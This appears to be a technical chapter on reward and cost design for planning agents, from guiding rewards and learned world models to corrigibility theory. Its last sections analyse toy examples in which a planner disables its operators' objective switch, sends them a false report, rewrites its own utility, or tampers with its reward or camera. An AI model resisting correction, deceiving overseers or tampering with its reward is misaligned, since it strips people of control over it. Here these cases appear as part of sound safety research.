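The experiments used Marble Maze, a 5 × 5 grid with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. The designer's reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and a pit sends the agent back to the start. The researchers found guiding rewards using a method from Sorg, Singh and Lewis's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), which adjusts the reward slightly after each step in the direction that should raise the designer's score. Earlier searches tried every candidate, which becomes impractical for large sets, as *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2018) points out.

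One planner was Sparse Sampling, which builds a complete tree by sampling a few random results of every action, in this case two. Moves went sideways 20 percent of the time. The experiments used search depths of one to four and averaged results over 100 trials. At each depth, the learned guiding rewards beat the learned leaf evaluations and brought the agent close to optimal behaviour. When the leaf evaluation was the true value $V^*$, searching three steps ahead did worse than searching one step ahead, because every extra level added sampling errors.

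The other planner was UCT, the tree search that POMCP extends to hidden states. It ran 100 simulations per move in a maze where moves never failed. UCT's early simulations try poor actions, and those that fall into a pit lower the average return for a good route. Learned guiding rewards led to nearly optimal behaviour at every depth tested, up to 15. Leaf evaluations helped less at depth 15 than at depth 5.

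Marble Maze suits guiding rewards because its pits expose the weaknesses of both planners. In Othello, a much larger problem, Sorg found mixed results. UCT scored 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. The guiding rewards and leaf evaluations used the same 64 board features. At a horizon of two moves, guiding rewards had no advantage. At 16 moves, they were better than every leaf evaluation, and at 32, the best guiding reward and the best leaf evaluation did about equally well.

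Finding a guiding reward also takes computing time that could go into planning. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) divided the time between a planner and a *critic* that adjusts the planner's reward as it runs. On a small foraging grid, agents with less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision did better with the critic. With more time, they did better by planning further ahead with the designer's reward. In Othello, the critic nearly doubled the time per move at the largest setting, but agents with a critic still outperformed those without one given the same time.

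### A shorter horizon than the designer's

A designer may also do better by giving the planner a smaller discount factor, $\gamma$, than the one used to evaluate its policy, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, for planners whose world model comes from limited data.

Suppose an agent can take 6 points now or choose one of ten roads, each of which leads to 10 points several steps later with probability 0.5. Ignoring discounting, each road is worth 5 points, so the agent should take the 6. But suppose its world model is based on only five recorded trips along each road. A road looks better than 6 points if at least four of its five trips succeeded, which happens 19 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten roads looks that good is 87 percent. A planner with a long horizon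 therefore usually takes a road and averages 5.1 points, while a planner that ignores distant rewards gets 6. But the second planner would choose wrongly if one of the roads really did lead to the reward nine times in ten.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, the problem that DESPOT's penalty on large policies addresses. If $\gamma$ is zero and no actions tie, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the transition probabilities. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could be optimal, so errors in the data have more chances to make a bad one look best. With high probability, the total reward lost is at most

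$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead, and the second is the loss from errors in the model. In the second term, $n$ is the number of samples for each action in each state, $|\Pi_{R,\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Raising $\gamma$ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second.

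The bound explains the trade-off but is too loose to use for choosing a horizon. With 10 states, two actions, rewards from 0 to 1, a $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ of 0.99 and 20 samples of each state-action pair, the lowest upper limit it gives on the loss, at 95 percent confidence, is 99.8 out of a possible 100.

The experiments are better evidence. They used 1,000 random problems of that size, with models built from 5 to 50 short recorded runs. The best $\gamma$ for the planner averaged less than 0.65, a horizon of about three steps, even though plans were evaluated at 0.99, a horizon of about 100. The best $\gamma$ rose with more data. UCT showed the same pattern on the problem where a robot looks for valuable rocks, even though its simulator was accurate. An intermediate search depth always scored highest, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

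In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) extend the analysis to hidden states. A short horizon loses little when actions have little influence on what happens next. They prove that if the agent acts on a summary of its past that keeps everything relevant to the current state, hiding the state can reduce this influence but never increase it. They conclude that a short horizon may be especially useful in POMDPs, though they describe part of their bound as quite loose.

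### Keeping two files

The reward in a planner's input file may therefore differ from what anyone wants maximised. An auditor who took the hidden-worm reward at face value would conclude that the designer cared almost seven times as much about neglected actions as about eating. The extra term would fail the checks that Knox and colleagues applied to driving rewards, but the agent ate almost nothing without it.

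Designers can reply that they keep two files, one for the planner and one for evaluating behaviour, and that an auditor should read the second. This would improve on the driving papers, which mixed shaping terms with the real objective, because the evaluation file could state only the designer's aims.

But the evaluating file affects behaviour only through the search for a guiding reward, and that search can miss events too rare to appear in its tests. In the first worm experiment, Sorg and colleagues compared rewards over 10,000 simulated steps. An accident that happens once in 100,000 steps would be absent from 90 percent of runs that long, so its penalty in the evaluating file, however large, would usually have no influence on the guiding reward.

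Changing the evaluating file also has no effect until somebody repeats the search. Suppose the gain from the shortcut rises from 1 point to 3, and an engineer enters the new figure in both files. The shortcut is still a bad choice, with an expected value of −7. But with the old 2-point penalty, the planner estimates its value at 1 whenever the sample contains no accident, so it takes the shortcut 61 percent of the time.

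Upgrading the planner can also cause trouble, as the robot with the bonus showed. When there is no discounting, an auditor can check for this fault by testing whether the added rewards cancel around every loop. Stepping right and then back adds 3 − 3 = 0 with the potential, but 3 with the bonus. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies, which could support a broader check. However, the rewards that helped most in Marble Maze were not potential-based, so they would fail the loop check. A designer may have to choose between a reward that remains safe with a better planner and one that works best with the current planner.

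In some systems the guiding reward can change while the system runs. Bratman and colleagues' critic can choose a new reward at every step. In CoRAL, the 2026 system for robot arms, a language model can rewrite the planner's cost function after repeated failures. An auditor can read such a system's evaluating file in advance, but can find out which reward guided a particular action only if the system kept a log.

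## Planning with learned world models: LeCun's cost module and its tests

A guiding reward that suits one planner can fail with another. Similarly, an objective that works with one world model can fail with another, especially when a neural network learns the model from images. The network also learns how to represent each situation, and the objective can score only what the representation contains. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build AI systems around such models and argues that a separate objective will make them safe by design. Researchers have since tested several planners of this kind. In 2026, one study traced many of the failures to the objective, and another traced many to the world model.

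### A fixed cost and a trainable critic

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent made of separate modules. A perception network turns camera images into a list of numbers that represents the current state. A world model predicts how those numbers will change after each action. A *cost module* scores the predicted states, and an *actor* searches for the actions with the lowest total, carries out the first and plans again. The cost of a state $s$ is

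$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

The first sum is the *intrinsic cost*, which engineers write and which stays fixed during learning. LeCun suggests terms that raise the cost for physical damage, a low battery and human pain, and terms that lower it when the agent meets new situations or sees people happy. The second sum is the *critic*, a network that learns from experience to predict later intrinsic costs. Like leaf evaluation, it estimates the cost beyond the point where the search stops. The *configurator* module sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ for the current task.

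LeCun's later talks divide the objective by purpose. The lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) distinguish a *task objective*, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, from *guardrail objectives*, which are fixed terms for safety. A robot carrying a hot pan to the sink could have a task cost for the pan's final distance from the sink and a guardrail cost for coming too near a person at any step. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for an April 2026 lecture, keeps this division. By then LeCun was executive chairman of AMI Labs, which had raised over $1 billion to develop world models, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

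The planner minimises both kinds of objective when it chooses an action, so a new guardrail would affect the next decision. This is why LeCun claims that such systems are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts them with large language models, whose developers rely on fine-tuning for safety.

Several features of the 2022 design weaken that claim. LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must not be changed by learning or from outside, to keep the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. The same rule would stop an engineer from repairing a faulty term in a running system. The configurator can also change how much each fixed term matters, because it sets the weights $u_i$, and a term with a weight of zero has no effect on the plan. An auditor who had read every intrinsic term would still need to know how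 the configurator sets the weights. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed how to build and train the configurator among the details still to be defined.

LeCun also proposes training a fast policy to copy the planner's choices on familiar tasks. A new guardrail would not affect that policy until somebody retrained it.

The design also does not specify what the guardrails should contain. In the 2024 slides, LeCun proposes to solve the alignment problem by trial and error in sandboxed systems, and he compares designing objectives to making laws. A planner's search could find loopholes in a cost function, as people do in laws.

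### Objections on the Alignment Forum

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made that argument in detail in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), published on the Alignment Forum. He accepts that the architecture might lead to a safe system, but argues that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost to make it safe.

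Byrnes starts with the terms for hunger, pain and curiosity. If a low battery has a cost, and the world model predicts that people might not recharge the agent, then plans that give the agent control over its own charging will score better. The agent may need curiosity to learn, and removing these terms would not be enough anyway, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentive to gain power and resources. Byrnes argues that people who feel hunger and pain can still be good colleagues because they also have other motives, such as kindness, which engineers would have to build into the agent.

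LeCun suggests cost terms for kindness, but only in a few phrases. Byrnes guesses at how an engineer might build one. People would rate video frames on questions such as whether a human is in pain or is praising the robot. A network would learn to predict the ratings, and the engineer would freeze it and put it in the cost module. A scene of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking the machine, might get a perfect score. The planner would also search for anything the frozen network scores wrongly, such as a film with odd textures that scores higher than any real scene. The critic has a similar weakness, because a search over enough unusual plans will favour those whose cost the critic underestimates.

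In reply to Byrnes, one reader pointed out that the cost module probably doesn't take raw video as input. LeCun's paper supports this, since the module's input is the state from the perception module or the world model. Byrnes answered that this creates a new puzzle, because the representation changes as the networks learn but the intrinsic cost has to stay the same. Suppose a term for dangerous heat uses the seventeenth number in the representation. If further training moves that information to other numbers, the term will still use the seventeenth number and will no longer measure heat.

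Byrnes and another commenter also disagreed about how much the separation helps. Byrnes thinks it helps because researchers who know where the world model and the critic are, and what each does, can intervene on either one, even if both consist of unreadable numbers. The commenter doubted that the labels would stay accurate, since values and planning could leak into the world model during training. Byrnes replied that the agent in his scenario could do harm even if every module performed only its own function.

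A longer response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture. It offers what it calls responses, not solutions, to the problem of plans that exploit the critic. The main one is that agents should reason from explicit scientific theories instead of intuitive guesses. That might reduce the critic's errors, but somebody would still have to write the intrinsic cost.

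### A goal image instead of a reward

The planners that exist are much simpler than the 2022 design. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes planning as specifying a desired state and searching for the actions that lead to it, and this is roughly what current systems do. The user of *DINO-WM* (2024) supplies a photograph of the desired result. A vision network turns the photograph and the current camera image into lists of numbers, called *embeddings*. The world model then predicts the embedding that would follow from a sequence of actions, and the planner minimises

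$$\mathcal{C} = \lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert^2$$

where $\hat z_T$ is the predicted embedding after the last action and $z_g$ is the embedding of the goal image. The double bars mean that the planner subtracts the two lists number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, presents a smaller system that learns its embeddings and its predictions together. V-JEPA 2-AC, which LeCun's 2026 slides give as an example of robot planning, works in a similar way, according to Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*.

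The objective is still separate, and a user can change it by taking another photograph. But nobody wrote that distance to state what matters. An auditor who reads the objective finds a one-line formula and a picture. The weights that a reward file would list are implicit in the vision network, which determines how far each change in the scene moves the embedding.

Suppose the photograph shows a cube in a tray and the robot's arm raised. If taking the cube out of the tray adds 4 to the squared distance and lowering the arm adds 9, the planner will rank a raised arm with the cube out of the tray above a lowered arm with the cube in it, even if the user didn't care about the arm. By contrast, when GPT-4 wrote reward functions for robots, a user could see a term for the front feet and ask GPT-4 to remove it.

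The formula also falls short of expected utility, because the world model in DINO-WM predicts one future for each plan. If the true outcome $z$ is uncertain, its expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z - z_g\rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbb{E}[z] - z_g\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert z - \mathbb{E}[z]\rVert^2$$

A network trained to minimise squared prediction error learns the average outcome, $\mathbb{E}[z]$, so a planner that uses it computes only the first term. Suppose a throw lands one unit to the left or right of the target with equal probability. Its average outcome is on target, so the planner gives it a cost of 0, although its expected cost is 1. The planner will therefore choose the throw over a gentle push that always ends half a unit away and has a cost of 0.25.

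As a remedy, LeCun's 2024 slides propose giving the world model an extra random input, so that the planner could sample several futures and plan for the average or the worst of them. The same slides list planning under uncertainty as an unsolved problem.

### The cross-entropy method

To find the actions, these systems commonly use the *cross-entropy method*. *Back to the Features* (2025), which presents a world model trained on video, describes a version that starts with a normal distribution for every action in the plan, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the standard settings for DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, the planner then repeats these steps 30 times:

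1. Draw 300 action sequences from the current distributions.
2. Use the world model to predict the final embedding for each one.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Set the mean and variance of each distribution to those of the 30 sequences.

The method uses the final mean as its plan. Because it averages the best tenth of its samples, one lucky sample affects the plan less than in Predictive Sampling, which keeps only the best sample.

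Suppose the plan is a single number and the best value is 3. Six samples drawn around a mean of 0 might be −1.2, −0.4, 0.3, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.1. Keeping the best two gives a new mean of 1.85 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If the best two in the next round are 2.2 and 2.4, the mean rises to 2.3 and the standard deviation falls to 0.1. The search is now so narrow that it may stop well short of 3. Larger samples make this less likely, but the method is not guaranteed to find the best plan.

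Returning the mean can also produce a bad plan. If half of the best sequences pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean runs straight into it, but later rounds usually settle on one side.

### Replacing only the objective

*LeWorldModel* acknowledges that its system can plan only over short horizons and suggests world models with several levels of detail as a remedy. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Joyjeet Singh (2026) found a different cause of this limit in TwoRoom, a LeWorldModel test environment that simulates two rooms separated by a wall with a door. In Singh's reproduction of LeWorldModel, the planner reached 94 percent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 percent of goals 100 steps away.

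Singh first checked the world model. When it predicted 75 steps ahead, its error was 19 percent of the error from assuming that nothing would move. The planner searched only 25 steps ahead, so the model was accurate well beyond that range.

He then compared the distance between embeddings with the true distance between positions, for 7,140 pairs of positions:

| True distance (arena units) | Average distance between embeddings |
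|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The embedding distance hardly changes beyond about 80 units from the goal, and it falls beyond about 120. A planner far from its goal can therefore lower its cost by moving further away. In 26 of the 37 failed attempts at distant goals, the agent finished further from the goal than it had started.

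The embeddings did contain the agent's position. Singh fitted a linear formula to 350 images, and on 150 new images it recovered the position with an average error of 1.7 units. His first new cost was the distance between the positions decoded from the predicted state and the goal. He also trained a small network to estimate how many steps apart two recorded images were, and used its estimate as another cost. The rest of the system stayed the same. The table shows how many of 50 distant goals the planner reached with each cost, including tests with the originally released LeWorldModel weights.

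| World model | Embedding distance | Decoded position | Estimated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's reproduction | 26% | 88% | 98% |
| Original authors' weights | 14% | 70% | 34% |

The estimated steps worked best in the reproduction even though they tracked straight-line distance less closely than the decoded position did. Two points on opposite sides of the wall may be close together but many steps apart. For pairs of points at the same true distance, the network's estimate was 24 percent higher when the wall lay between them, while the original cost was 4 percent lower.

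With the original authors' weights, the same method did much worse. The network had learned from embeddings of real images, but in planning it had to score predicted embeddings, and its average error rose from 10.4 to 18.0 steps. Training it on both kinds reduced the error on predicted embeddings to 8.2 steps, and the 34 percent in the table was measured after that change. This is a small version of the puzzle Byrnes raised. A fixed cost can stop measuring what its designers intended when the representation it scores changes.

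The cost based on decoded position is also the only one of the three that a person can easily read, because it is a distance on a map. An engineer could add a guardrail for a forbidden part of the arena in the same units. The cost based on estimated steps comes from a second neural network, so an auditor would have to test it to find out what it measures.

Singh tested one toy environment, TwoRoom, with only one training run for each version of the world model. Few environments have a state as simple as a position on a floor plan. But he gave both costs the same starting points and goals, and in the reproduction, the planner using the decoded position solved every problem it had solved with the original cost, plus 31 more. This is strong evidence that the decoded position works better in TwoRoom, and a good reason to run the same comparison in other environments.

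### Longer searches and worse plans

Tian and colleagues studied what happens when the world model makes mistakes. They ran the cross-entropy method on released world models and carried out the current plan in the simulator after every round of the search. In the Wall task, where DINO-WM also has to guide an agent through a door between two rooms, 56 percent of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30 rounds (the standard setting), and 28 percent after 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the 30 rounds, so the plans appeared to be improving.

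A plan can have a low predicted cost because it is good or because the world model is wrong about it, and the search keeps both kinds. If the world model wrongly predicts complete success for one bad plan in 1,000, a search that tries 300 independent plans has a 26 percent chance of finding such a plan, and a search that tries 9,000 is almost certain to. The cross-entropy method doesn't draw its plans independently, but it also moves towards the lowest predicted costs. POMCP searches with a simulator that its designers trust, and more simulations bring its estimates closer to the truth. When the model is learned, more simulations can also lead the search to more of the model's errors.

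Tian and colleagues compare such a plan to an *adversarial example*, an image adjusted until a classifier confidently mislabels it. Earlier work had described planners exploiting learned models, but researchers had considered the cross-entropy method comparatively robust. Tian and colleagues measured this exploitation by counting the problems that a planner had solved after some round but failed with its final plan. They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14 and 68 percent of the problems solved earlier, and in the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent. Some combinations used MPPI, a planner that averages all its sampled plans and gives more weight to those with lower costs.

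On Wall, they traced the errors to the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The world model learned from both and underestimated by half how far an action changes the position, so the planner chose actions that were too large. Training the model further on corrected positions raised the success rate from 39 to 82 percent. Reading the objective would not have revealed this fault, and the model's error on validation data looked normal.

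On Wall, the predicted cost was also little better than guessing at separating plans that would fail from plans that would succeed. It scored 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Measures of how unusual the predicted states were did little better. The predicted ending of a bad plan looked like an ordinary scene because the search had selected for endings that resembled the goal.

Guardrails have this problem too, because in LeCun's design they score predicted states. If the world model wrongly predicts that a plan stays clear of people, the guardrail adds nothing to the plan's cost, however large the penalty. The planners that Tian and colleagues tested had no guardrails, so their results don't show how often this would happen. LeCun's 2024 slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems.

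### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues then added a *round-trip check* as a term in the cost. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the actions that would lead from one to the other. If the estimate differs from the planned actions, the prediction is probably wrong. For example, the mismatch is large when the plan includes a huge step but the predicted states are only a normal step apart.

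The world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five lead to the same place. Moving 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1 units ends where moving 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0 does. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. The new cost of a plan $a$ is

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a)$$

where $\hat c(a)$ is the predicted cost, $r(a)$ is the average squared mismatch and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the plans in the current round. The setting $\beta$ determines how much the check counts. The table gives success rates for a single search, without replanning.

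| World model and task | Planner | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | cross-entropy | 39% | 76% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 24% | 55% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, moving a cube | cross-entropy | 64% | 79% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | cross-entropy | 77% | 81% |
| JEPA-WM, pushing a block | cross-entropy | 67% | 52% |

The check added 0.2 to 3.1 percent to planning time. It brought no significant gain for planners that rarely lost a solved problem, and the last row shows that it can lower success. Tian and colleagues recommend first running a planner on about 50 problems to find out whether it needs the check.

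Replanning also reduces the damage. On Wall, the standard procedure with replanning stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and a second plan can recover from a bad first one. Under this procedure, the cross-entropy method succeeded 88 percent of the time without the check and 89 percent with it. On the cube-moving task, the check still raised the success rate, from 70 to 81 percent.

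The mismatch term, like DESPOT's penalty on large policies, is in the objective only because of a weakness elsewhere in the system. The ratio of standard deviations adjusts the term to the scale of the cost, so an engineer could rescale the objective without choosing a new $\beta$. DESPOT's penalty has no such adjustment.

### Accurate predictions and useful plans

Researchers use the term *objective mismatch* for the difference between what a world model is trained to do and what the planner needs from it. Training rewards accurate prediction averaged over all the data, but a planner may depend on a few details, such as the position of a door. A model that predicts the floor and walls perfectly but misplaces the door by half a metre can have a lower average error than one that blurs the walls and gets the door right. The planner would still do better with the second model.

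Tian and colleagues found that a correction to the TwoRoom model cut its prediction error on validation data from 0.066 to 0.012 but did not improve the planner's success rate, which moved from 77 to 76 percent. The share of solved problems that the planner lost rose from 7 to 10 percent.

Singh argues for a stronger effect, but his evidence is mixed. He compared four versions of LeWorldModel and reports that success on distant goals rose exactly with how well embedding distance matched true distance, and fell as predictions became more accurate. His figures support the first half of that claim:

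| Version | One-step prediction error | Match with true distance | Distant goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2 | 0.829 | 0.872 | 80% |
| Run 0 | not given | 0.846 | 66% |
| Main reproduction | 0.116 | 0.445 | 26% |
| Original authors' weights | 0.410 | 0.423 | 14% |

The main reproduction had the lowest prediction error but reached more goals than the original authors' weights, so the ranking by goals reached isn't simply the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. The versions also differed in how many past images they used, how they encoded actions and how they scaled the images, and Singh says he can't separate these causes. The table does show that choosing a model by prediction error alone would have ruled out the version that planned best with the original cost.

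One response to the mismatch is to train the world model only on what affects value. Under the principle of *value equivalence*, a model with rewards $\tilde R$ and transition probabilities $\tilde T$ is good enough if, for every state, every action and every value function $v$ in a chosen set,

$$\tilde R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s,a,s')\,v(s') = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,v(s')$$

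A planner using the Bellman equation compares these quantities to choose an action, so its model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect them. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned chess and Go without a programmed simulator for its search, uses a similar model. DeepMind trained the model to predict rewards, values and moves, but did not require it to reproduce the board.

Such a model saves effort, but it is tied to one objective. Suppose a robot can fetch a parcel by either of two routes. Each takes five steps, each step subtracts 1 and the parcel is worth 20, so both routes are worth 15. On one of them the robot breaks a vase half the time. The reward function has no term for the vase, so a model that leaves the vase out is value equivalent to the real environment. If an engineer later adds a penalty of 50 for a broken vase, the true value of that route falls to −10. The planner will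 still value it at 15 and behave as before, because its model never predicts a broken vase.

A larger set of value functions makes the model safer to reuse. If the set contains every possible function of the state, only the true transition probabilities satisfy the equation, and the model is useful for any objective that depends on those states. Predictive training without a reward aims for something closer to this. Singh's experiment shows the benefit, because he could build a cost from positions even though LeWorldModel had not been trained to output them.

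LeCun's architecture falls somewhere between the two. He wants world models to discard details that they cannot predict or that are irrelevant. In the 2022 design, relevance depends on the task, because the configurator adjusts perception and the world model as well as the cost. A robot configured to carry a pan might keep no information about a child's toy on the floor. A guardrail about toys would then have nothing to measure, even if its formula were correct and unchanged.

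An engineer can check for this before adding a guardrail by testing whether a simple formula can recover the relevant fact from the embeddings, as Singh did for position. The test must include predicted embeddings as well as those of real images, because the planner applies the guardrail to predictions. It must also cover the plans the search selects, because these are the most likely to exploit the model's errors.

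## Changing the objective of a planner that can foresee the change

An engineer who adds a guardrail to a robot's planner doesn't have to worry that the planner will act to prevent the edit, because the robot's world model predicts how cubes and doors move, not changes to the robot's own software. AI safety researchers have worked out what could happen if a planner did predict such changes. Most of their results are theorems about idealised agents, but one small example is enough to understand them.

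Suppose a machine makes 10 units a day for two days, and its objective counts the red ones. Overnight, its operators will switch the objective to counting blue ones. The machine can prevent this by disabling the switch on the first day, but that takes time, so it would make only 9 units that day.

If the machine allows the switch, it will make 10 red units on the first day and 10 blue ones on the second. Its present objective counts only red units, so this plan scores 10. If it disables the switch, it will make 9 red units on the first day and 10 on the second, which scores 19. A planner that foresees the switch and maximises its present objective therefore disables the switch, although nobody gave it a goal of protecting itself.

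A planner whose world model leaves out the switch expects to make red units on both days. It predicts a score of 20 for doing nothing and 19 for disabling the switch, so it does nothing, and the operators' change takes effect.

### Which objective scores the second day

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compared three kinds of agent that can rewrite their own objective or policy. The *realistic* agent scores the future by its present objective and predicts that its later actions will follow the later one. The *ignorant* agent also uses its present objective, but predicts its later actions as if nothing would change. The *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by whatever objective it will have by then. In the example, their scores are:

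| Agent | Allow the switch | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 10 | 19 |
| Ignorant | 20 | 19 |
| Hedonistic | 20 | 19 |

The hedonistic agent accepts the operators' switch, because by the second day it will be counting blue units. But it would score higher with an objective that counted every day as a million units, whatever the agent made. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to an objective that gives everything the top score is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. They describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and enters a command that sets its utility to 1 forever.

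The realistic agent never does this, because an agent that no longer cared about chess would win fewer games, and the realistic agent judges that outcome by its original objective. The proof shows that any change the agent makes to itself leaves its later actions just as good by the original objective. The paper acknowledges that, for the same reason, the agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in that objective.

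The ignorant agent doesn't resist, but it can damage itself by accident. Suppose the machine could make half a unit more on the first day by overwriting the file that holds its objective. The ignorant agent predicts a total of 20.5 and overwrites the file, because its world model doesn't connect the file with what it will do on the second day.

### Rocks, diamonds and reward tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, extended this analysis to reward functions that people update while the agent runs. An agent tampers with its reward function if it changes the function or avoids a correction in a way the designers did not intend. One remedy, *current-reward-function optimisation*, is to score the whole future by the present reward function. If $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings of the reward function at step $t$,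 the agent at step $k$ maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

This removes the hedonistic agent's reason to tamper, but when the agent predicts its own actions, it can still either take later changes into account or ignore them.

The paper illustrates the difference with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the reward function if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two squares, one that reverses the reward for rocks and one for diamonds. The researchers worked out the best behaviour for each kind of agent by reasoning, and the table shows the results.

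| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Reward under whatever function is in force at each step | Makes both objects valuable and collects both |
| Reward under the present function, allowing for later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Reward under the present function, ignoring later changes | Passes the user and collects diamonds |
| Reward under the user's intended function, which it has to learn | Goes straight to the user and collects diamonds |

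An agent that ignores changes to its reward function has no reason to influence the function, if the function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This condition fails if, for example, a supplier sends extra metal to any machine set to blue, enough for 5 more units on the second day. A machine set to red that ignores how a switch to blue would affect its own behaviour would expect 25 red units with the switch and 20 without it, so it would try to cause the switch. The proof also requires rewards to depend on the state of the world, not on the settings themselves.

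Everitt and colleagues leave the choice between the two designs to the user. An agent that takes future changes to its reward function into account will protect that function from accidents, while an agent that ignores such changes lets people correct the function.

An agent can also tamper with the information its reward function receives. In a second grid, it can in effect tape pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's belief about the world, which includes the fact that it taped the pictures there. But the reward function then has to interpret that belief correctly, even if retraining changes how the numbers that encode it represent the world. Byrnes raised the same difficulty about LeCun's cost module.

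### Compensating the planner for the switch

A simpler approach is to penalize disabling the switch. With a penalty of 15, disabling it scores only 4. But suppose the machine can instead send the operators a false report that customers want red, which also lowers its score by 1. If the report persuades them to cancel the switch, the machine scores 19. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) that penalties leave the incentive in place and make the agent search for actions the penalties don't cover. They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it.

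*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) aims to remove the incentive itself. It describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system if it turns against people. A capable system would try to take control of the detonator unless it scored the explosion and its own survival equally.

The designer could start by giving the machine an objective that counts red units before the switch and blue units after it. Whether this works depends on how fast the machine makes blue units. If it makes only 6 a day, allowing the switch scores 16 and disabling it scores 19, so the machine would disable it. If it makes 14 a day, allowing the switch scores 24, and the machine would even spend a unit to cause an unplanned switch. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the first problem arises when the score after a switch is too low and the second when it is too high. *Shutdown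 seeking AI* (2024) defends systems that seek their own shutdown and argues that they need not manipulate people into shutting them down.

Soares and colleagues' version of the method adds a correction $f$. If $U_N$ is the normal objective, $U_S$ the objective after the switch and $a_1$ the first action, the agent receives $U_S + f(a_1)$ after a switch, where

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no switch}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{switch}; a_1]$$

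| Blue units on the second day | Allow, uncorrected | Correction | Allow, corrected | Disable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | +4 | 20 | 19 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 19 |
| 14 | 24 | −4 | 20 | 19 |

With the correction, the machine never gives up any fraction of a unit to prevent or cause the switch, and it makes blue units afterwards. Before the switch, it behaves exactly like a machine that believes no switch will happen. This compensation therefore has the same effect as leaving the switch out of the world model. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also makes this connection.

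*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies a similar correction to a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot loses a point if a spot check finds that it gave a wristband to someone under 18 or refused one to an adult. At the bar, it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Without the correction, giving wristbands only to people who look old enough earns an average of about 0.50 points per visitor, while giving them to everyone earns 0.99. The correction cancels whatever the robot could gain at the bar from its choices at the door. The robot then gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and still serves drinks later.

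### What compensation leaves out

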